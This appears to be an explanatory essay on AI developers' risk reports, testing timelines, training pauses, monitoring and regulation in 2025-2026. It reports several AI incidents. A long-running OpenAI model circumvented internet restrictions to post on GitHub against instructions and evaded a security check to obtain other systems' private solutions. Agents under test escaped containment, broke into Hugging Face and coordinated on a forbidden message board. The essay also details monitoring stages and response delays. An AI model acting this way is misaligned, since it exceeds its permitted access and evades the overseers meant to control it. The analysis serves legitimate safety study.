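A second gap was in Anthropic's filters for biological weapons, which did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

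Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", because the February report had not considered these platforms. It also thinks the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. Ord and his colleagues made the same point about physicists' calculations, which can be correct and still leave out the way something goes wrong. Here the omission was an ordinary software setting, which more research on the models' goals would not have found.

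### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Even a low probability of such a harm could be unacceptable. A 1 in 100 risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 risk means 80,000. Many people would call both risks low, but the first is 100,000 times Price's crude limit of 1 in 10 million, and the second is 100 times it.

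The words are also easy to confuse. Until Anthropic (2026) corrected it on 25 June, the summary of the report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", while the main text gave it as "very low". Less than two months later, the main news in the August report was a change from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a more formal structure than the pilot, with eight main claims. It divides misalignment into three kinds. One is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. Another is unknown and "pervasive", which means that it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. The last is unknown and appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is

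probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

and the total is the sum of all three.

This is a sensible way to organise the argument, but the main claims are expressed in words, and the formula requires numbers. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 40% chance that people fail to prevent the harm. Assuming that failure would mean extinction, the risk is 1 in 250 if "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, and 1 in 25,000 if it means 1 in 10,000. Two readers could therefore accept every claim in the report and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

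The claims also depend on each other. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Eight claims that share a weakness give much less protection than eight independent ones, just as backup computers give less protection when they all run the same faulty program.

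In 2025 Anthropic said it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason not to invent a precise figure, and Compton's three in a million shows how long a made-up number can last. But Anthropic could still give a range, or a maximum it would be willing to defend. A statement that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would give reviewers a specific claim to dispute and let people add up the risk over time. If Anthropic published three reports a year and each covered a risk of 1 in 1,000, the total over ten years would be about 3% for Anthropic alone.

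A numerical estimate would also make the sabotage rating clearer, because that rating covers an indirect harm. Anthropic focuses most on cases in which a model could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half. If the chance were 10% without the model, an increase of half would bring it to 15%. A 1 in 1,000 probability of this happening would add 1 in 20,000 to the risk of catastrophe, and "low" could describe either figure.

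### How much outside checking there is

The August report came out on 14 August and covers the situation up to 15 July. That is a shorter delay than the pilot's, although models also change faster now. Model 2, one of the models it covers, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not run its full set of pre-release tests on it. The report does describe a review before models enter internal use, which is important because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released.

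Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the August assessment, with access to internal documents, messages and code. The review took 24 minutes. It called the assessment largely faithful, but said that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", partly because some test material had leaked into training data. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was especially informative about alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first in more detail.

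A cheap review that can read everything may find mistakes that people would miss. But it is not independent, because the developer trained the reviewer. A misaligned model might also misjudge the evidence about its own alignment. The conflict of interest is acknowledged in the review.

Outsiders have had much more limited access before releases. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but did not have enough difficult tasks ready to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and received no payment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the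 final text. This review is close to the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, can demand an external review of the risk reports. The trust had not asked for one when the August report came out, but METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as "relatively lightweight", because the reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing.

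A more thorough review followed on 5 November, nearly 12 weeks after the report. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk. An early warning is useful only if people recognise it, and Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed.

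The public cannot easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. That is a reasonable compromise for trade secrets, but everyone else has to trust METR.

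### Changing the thresholds

By August, Anthropic had also changed two of the thresholds in its policy. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may already significantly help people trying to make these weapons, but do not meet the new threshold.

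There may be good reasons for the change, since old thresholds can turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that could never relax a rule would hesitate to adopt strict ones. But a threshold does little to limit risk if the company can rewrite it as its models approach it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such policies were originally meant as promises to take a particular step if a particular thing happened. He now expects Anthropic and its rivals to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respond to an obvious danger even if no model has crossed one. He thinks both companies have mostly made good release decisions so far, which is an argument for trusting their judgement, but thresholds were supposed to make that trust less necessary.

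He also doubts that Anthropic's list of eight sabotage pathways is enough, since preparing for eight known dangers teaches little about any others. He is sceptical, too, when Anthropic finds it reassuring that a fault is context-dependent, because the context might be one in which the model has a lot to gain. Byrnes has a similar worry about testing an AGI while it has little power. Even so, thezvi agrees with the "low" rating for current models and praises Anthropic for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet.

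Other critics object to what Anthropic is trying to build, however carefully it reports the risks. In November, shortly before the company sold shares to the public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders signed a statement against it. The statement, which appears in the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

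Anthropic had already argued in its February report that a safety-minded company at the frontier can do more good than harm. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe how other developers would behave if Anthropic stopped. The company has also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). It presented its share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks.

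## OpenAI from GPT-4's release testing to the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has changed the timing of its safety work more than Anthropic has. In 2023 it did most of its testing after training and before public release. By late 2026 it was also pausing training, because its models had started causing problems before anyone outside the company could use them.

### Six months for GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it spent six months of that time making the model safer and better aligned. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings to adjust the model.

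The evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. The early versions it saw were not capable of this. The team, which later became METR, could not give the model extra training for the task, and it never tested the version that OpenAI released.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to align a superintelligence. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem.

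Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

OpenAI pledged a share of the computing power it had in 2023, so even if it had kept the pledge, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its total as the company added more. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% of it in mid-2023 would be 2.5% by mid-2026. Outsiders also could not check the pledge, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used. The public learned about the shortfall from former staff and from people who spoke to reporters.

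### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

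Automation can save a lot of time, but to do as well in a week as in six months, testers would have to search about 26 times faster. Suppose they are equally likely to discover a particular fault on any day, and need two months on average. Without a speedup, they would have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months, and about an 11% chance in a week. A speedup that large may be realistic for a fixed set of questions that a computer can ask and mark. It is harder to believe for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because someone first has to notice something odd and then work out what to test.

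### Failures that the tests missed

In 2026 OpenAI found that more time before release would not have been enough. It had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods, and a small number of staff were using it. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, the model had also gone through the company's existing evaluations and then misbehaved in ways they had not captured.

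In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security check blocked it, it evaded the check and openly explained that it was doing so.

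OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to a result no one would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

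This is a fairly good example of the gradual deployment that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The failures were visible, nobody was badly hurt, and the company acted on them. The replay is weaker evidence, though, because OpenAI was testing its repairs on the kind of failure they were designed to fix. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model does not always repeat its bad behaviour in a replay, so some of the apparent improvement could be luck.

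The harm was small, but OpenAI could not fully undo it. Although it quickly took down the GitHub post, other contestants had already seen the model's method, and several record-setting entries later used it. This was good for the contest, but if a model published something dangerous, the publication would be just as hard to reverse.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious failure happened during safety testing. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models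 to target Hugging Face.

The attack lasted several days. The agents coordinated it on a shared message board they were not supposed to have, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers events between 26 June and 13 July.

A release date is a poor deadline for safety work. GPT-4's testers were trying to protect the public from a product, and they could assume the model would do little harm until it was released. But models that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face. Extra months of the same tests would have given such models more chances to escape, unless OpenAI had first improved the containment.

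In May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework still applied its risk assessments to models the company had released. It covered internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model would get around human oversight.

The incident also complicates the usual advice to test models at full strength. Testers have good reason to remove a model's safeguards, because an evaluation with them in place may understate what the model can do. But without those safeguards, testers rely more on the test environment to contain the model, and this reliance grows as models become more capable.

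### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It gradually restarted this work. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is adjusted according to how its attempts score. The largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned was still on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

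Another reason for the pause was a new model called Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it tightened security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that Astra had reached it, making it the first model to do so.

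OpenAI was right to act on a suspicion before it was sure, as a safety case requires, and the suspicion turned out to be correct.

The company also expanded its monitoring. It had concentrated on its frontier training runs and on models its staff were using, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or small piece of text, that it produces.
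2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read, and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to send out an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up worrying activity.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

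Even if everyone met their targets, a dangerous action could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system first detected it, about as long as the long-running model had taken to reach GitHub.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is unrelated to the 20% it pledged in 2023, which was a share of all its computing power at the time. If running monitored models took half of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take about 10% of the total. The pledge was also for research into how to prevent bad behaviour, not for detecting it.

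But spending on monitoring has one advantage over the pledge in that it grows with the activity that creates the danger. A team with a fixed budget can lose out whenever a product needs more chips. Once monitoring is a condition of running a model, the company has to spend more on it as it runs more models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

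Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that it matters most that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which need not mean a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*) that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

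Several people who had worked on safety at OpenAI had already left the company, including Heidecke, who had defended the shorter testing times in 2025, and Joshua Achiam, who had criticised AI safety researchers for ignoring established engineering practice.

### The September pause

About a month after the August announcement, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

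OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the environments in which it trains and tests new ones. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes some of what they found, including ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program contained), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better to find such holes in a deliberate test than in an accident, but the search is limited by the ability of the models that carry it out, and the environments will also have to contain later models.

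The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, although some research stayed on hold for longer. A delay that short would, by itself, reduce the risk only slightly. If safety work reduced the risk by 10% a year, as in the examples from Binder's model, 25 days would lower a 10% risk to about 9.9%. At the 70% annual reduction that Bostrom assumes for the first months after AGI arrives, it would fall to about 9.2%.

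A short pause can do much more if it is used to fix a particular fault, and OpenAI's pauses gave it time to do that. Pauses are less useful against a fault that nobody knows how to fix, such as hidden goals. More containment can limit the damage done by a model with hidden goals, but the model would still have those goals when OpenAI eventually released it.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence it should have before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The most important change is that the safety cases would come while the company can still change how it trains the model. In most proposals for AI they come at release, which was the main complaint of Feakins and her colleagues.

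A Chinese-language article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the requirements. The training team has to document three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** People and programs check the training data, and AI agents look for badly designed tasks that would reward a model for cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
- **Containment.** The team secures both the model's closed environment and the computers that host it, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
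- **Monitoring.** The system should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The executive in charge of the run is personally responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

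A written dissent should keep an objection from getting lost on its way to the top, as the engineers' objections did before the *Challenger* launch. A veto also lets the most cautious reviewer decide. If three reviewers judged independently and each had a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time.

The actual figure is probably lower because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same documents and may share the same blind spots. Some also have a strong professional interest in the run going ahead. A dissenter from another OpenAI team is only partly independent.

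Automatic pauses have a similar weakness. Stopping by default when nobody responds is sensible, but acknowledging an alert is easier than resolving it, as NASA's record with the O-rings shows. Monitors designed to miss very little will probably raise many false alarms, and staff may then get used to acknowledging alerts and carrying on.

The guidelines also require a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole. This is better than treating approval as permanent. In aviation, one newly discovered fault can ground every aircraft of the same type, and models that share training methods and computers can similarly share faults.

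After a serious incident, researchers have to run experiments to find out how the training produced the behaviour. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions when the investigation ends. Employees can ask to see the raw records.

These requirements describe what the company should examine and who decides, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a reviewer with a veto has no agreed threshold for using it. In Buhl and her colleagues' terms, the guidelines specify much of the evidence but leave out the objective.

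OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It was still putting them into practice when it published them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the same time and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

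### Can anyone write a convincing case?

Alek Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks safety cases are currently the wrong tool for deciding how fast to develop AI. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* gives two main objections.

The first is that a rule against dangerous releases may stop a company too late. A driver heading towards a cliff should not plan to brake only at the edge, even if they know exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. An unreleased model can also be dangerous, for example if spies steal it. Such a rule might also encourage companies to keep models private and avoid the riskier tests, so everyone would know less about what AI can do.

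OpenAI's guidelines partly address this, because they apply during training and can stop a run long before release. They may still let the company get quite close to danger, since the team only has to show that the next run is safe enough.

Westover's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to make judgement calls about confusing evidence under heavy pressure to say yes, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

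That seems right about a very capable model, and the problem gets worse as models get better at recognising tests. But a case can be useful even if it would not persuade a sceptic. The 2026 incidents involved ordinary faults in containment and monitoring, and a colleague assigned to find flaws in the argument might have noticed some of them. A dissent report is well suited to finding such faults, but it is much less likely to reveal whether a model would turn against people once it had the power to.

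If no convincing safety case can be made, an honest reviewer should use the veto. The real test of the guidelines will therefore be whether a reviewer does so when the run is profitable and nothing has gone wrong recently. OpenAI announced both of its pauses after its models had broken out of their limits, when stopping was easier to justify.

### Reviews at three stages

On 18 November OpenAI described how these measures fit together. It divides a model's development into three stages and requires a review before the model moves from one to the next.

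| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers training and testing it | Closed environments with no live internet access |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

GPT-4's six months of testing came just before the last of these stages. The reviews now start earlier, which fits the events of 2026, when the Hugging Face attack came from the first stage and the GitHub post from the second.

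During research, monitoring stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the targets from August still apply, people may first take up to an hour to receive an alert and decide what to do, so a faster switch would make little difference in those cases. The automatic stop is more valuable because it needs no human decision, but it works only for events that OpenAI has configured it to detect.

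The order of the stages creates another difficulty, because a model in the research stage may not have finished its alignment training. It could therefore be least trustworthy when OpenAI knows least about it. OpenAI relies on containment at that stage, so reviewers have to establish that the containment is strong enough for a model whose abilities nobody has fully measured.

### What outsiders can check

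In 2023, the public could see that about seven months had passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. There is no similarly simple figure for the 2026 models because OpenAI trains, tests, monitors and uses them at the same time. Most of what the public knows about the new controls comes from OpenAI.

Outsiders have had more access than before, though for short periods. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. METR says that, apart from the omissions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing from the published account that was important to the investigators' conclusions.

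Separately, one person from each group examined the company's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. A shorter public account, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), came out on 22 October. The exercise found gaps in the monitoring, and OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

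This exercise was far deeper than the usual review before a release. But a one-off inspection soon goes out of date at a company that changes this quickly. It covered the system as it was on 21 July, and by the time the public read about it, OpenAI had announced a new monitoring system and paused training twice.

Permanent access would help independent evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let them work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He hopes that this first phase will lead to the fuller access.

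OpenAI also has its own overseer, the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit that is supposed to keep the company to its mission. The September guidelines would give the committee access to safety cases, and give auditors enough access to verify them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to stop a release. That caution is justified, because nobody outside has seen the committee use this power, which makes it hard to assess.

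McKee (2026) suggests practical tests for claims like these in *Who Can Say No?*. A person controls an AI system if they can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and if they have something to lose by failing to act. A claim that such a person exists is checkable if it includes a name, a date, a number, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested.

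OpenAI does fairly well on the last of these, since it has stopped training twice and published how fast its switch works. It has done less on names, because the guidelines identify the reviewers only by job. McKee also wants developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. For checking, OpenAI could report how long each training run waited for its review, how long the dissenter had to study the case, and how often a reviewer used the veto. These figures would reveal very little about how the models work, and they would let outsiders see whether the time for checking was shrinking again, as it did between 2023 and 2025.

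## Proposals to make testing compulsory

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for stricter limits on their own industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies believe nobody can now safely release the companies' most powerful internal models. Yet a company can sincerely want more testing and still do too little, because a less careful rival might overtake it while it tests.

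### Why careful developers cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each developer has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a developer down, so the one with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. "Enmity", e, measures how much a developer minds losing, from e = 0, where a rival's safe success is as good as the developer's own, to e = 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

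Suppose two equally capable developers can each be careful, with a 10% risk of disaster, or hasty, with a 30% risk. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, that one finishes first. Each developer values its own success at 100 points, its rival's safe success at 20 and a disaster at 0, so e is 0.8.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
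| **A is careful** | 54 points each | A gets 14, B gets 70 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 70, B gets 14 | 42 points each |

If both developers are careful, each can expect 0.9 × (100 + 20)/2 = 54 points. A developer that cuts safety work alone can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70. If its rival has already cut safety work, doing the same raises its expected score from 14 to 42. Each developer therefore gains by cutting safety work whatever the other does. When both do, each expects 42 points instead of 54, and the risk to everyone else triples.

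A developer gains at most 28 points by rushing, so an expected penalty above 28 points makes care the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty itself must be above 56 points.

Developers that are less hostile to each other may not need a penalty. If each developer values a rival's safe success at 80 points, two careful developers get 81 points each, and one that is hasty while its rival is careful gets 70. But a developer that expects its rival to be hasty still does better by being hasty too, with 63 points instead of 56. The two therefore mainly need a reliable way to check on each other.

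In the full model, if two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford a safety level of only

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead. The runner-up could win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is content to lose only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that s can be at most Δ/e.

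If full safety would cost a developer a year, a three-month lead is worth 0.25. With e at 0.8, the leader would choose a safety level of about 0.31 and accept a 69% risk of disaster. The model assumes that an AI built with no safety work always causes a disaster, so the 69% is not a forecast. But the short lead is realistic, since Amodei has noted that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

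Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can grow when developers know more about each other's capabilities, which is a possible drawback of publishing capability scores. By contrast, information about each other's safety work makes it possible for developers to be careful in the low-enmity example.

### Does stopping alone only help others?

Developers often say that if they stopped, someone worse would take the lead. According to Dace's *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, warning that an unverifiable pause by one company could let the least cautious developers take the lead. The example above partly supports the argument, because if B is hasty, the risk is 30% whether or not A takes part.

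That assumes B will not react when A leaves. Suppose A's AI would have a 10% risk of causing disaster and B's would have a 14% risk, and that each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 12%. If A stops and B carries on as before, the risk rises to 14%, just as the developers say. But B has lost its closest rival, so it can slow down. If safety work cuts B's risk by 50% a year, less than three months of extra work would bring the risk back to 12%, and any further delay would make it lower than if A had stayed. If safety work cuts the risk by only 10% a year, getting back to 12% would take about a year and a half.

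B might not wait if a third company were close behind. The developers' argument is therefore strongest when several companies are competing closely, which is roughly their situation.

The argument that other companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own strategy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread from one company to the rest. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If Anthropic's example influences other companies this much, its decision to stop might influence them too. Amodei could reply that rivals copy practices that help them recruit, and that no company would copy one that ended its business. That is probably true, but it means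 that companies mostly copy each other's cheap safety measures, and that a law is needed to make them adopt expensive ones.

Häggström rejects the developers' argument. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. His principle is hard to dispute if stopping would cause a delay, but the developers deny that it would. Even if they are right, their argument is no reason to oppose a rule that binds every company at once.

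### What the law requires now

None of the main rules in force in late 2026 has a public risk threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on their new frontier models, and tell the state about serious incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, and leaves developers to choose and publish their own thresholds. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

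The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. It is more demanding than California's law. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and hold back any model whose risks are unacceptable. They choose the levels themselves, but the European Commission can challenge their choices and can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

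OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both sets of rules, and the framework shows how much they leave to the developer. In the highest of its three tiers for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. The company deploys a model only if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", and it keeps a written justification, but it gives no probability for "acceptable".

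**The United States.** A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The framework does not set a public threshold or require developers to publish their own. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard government testers apply.

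The federal government can still stop a model, and it has used that power without stating a threshold. In June the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. California requires companies to state thresholds but gives nobody the power to block a model.

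*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. As of early December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

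### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal closest to nuclear regulation. A regulator would set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and a developer would have to show that its work stays below every limit. The paper's main precedent is the American limit on core damage in reactors.

The sample limits include 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 100,000 for a major biological weapons risk, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These figures are only illustrations, and they need revision. Unlike the reactor limit, they have no time period, so the risk could add up across many models. The limit for concentration of power also seems too high. It is 100 times as high as the other two, yet a small group that used AI to take permanent control of the world might also cause an existential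 catastrophe.

Developers could support their case with technical evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. One test of the evidence from internal workings uses two models that give identical answers to a set of questions. One follows instructions reliably, and the other would disobey if it found no sign of being monitored. The developer has to tell them apart using only its tools for reading a model's internals. Guessing would get 20 such pairs right about once in a million attempts, so a good score would be strong evidence that the tools can distinguish the two kinds of model.

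Test scores would not show that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, since nobody can turn them into a probability of losing control of an AI. A regulator that applied the limits strictly would have to refuse any model capable of causing such a disaster. Under this proposal, that is the right result, because the developer has not shown that the risk is within the limits.

### The companies' proposals

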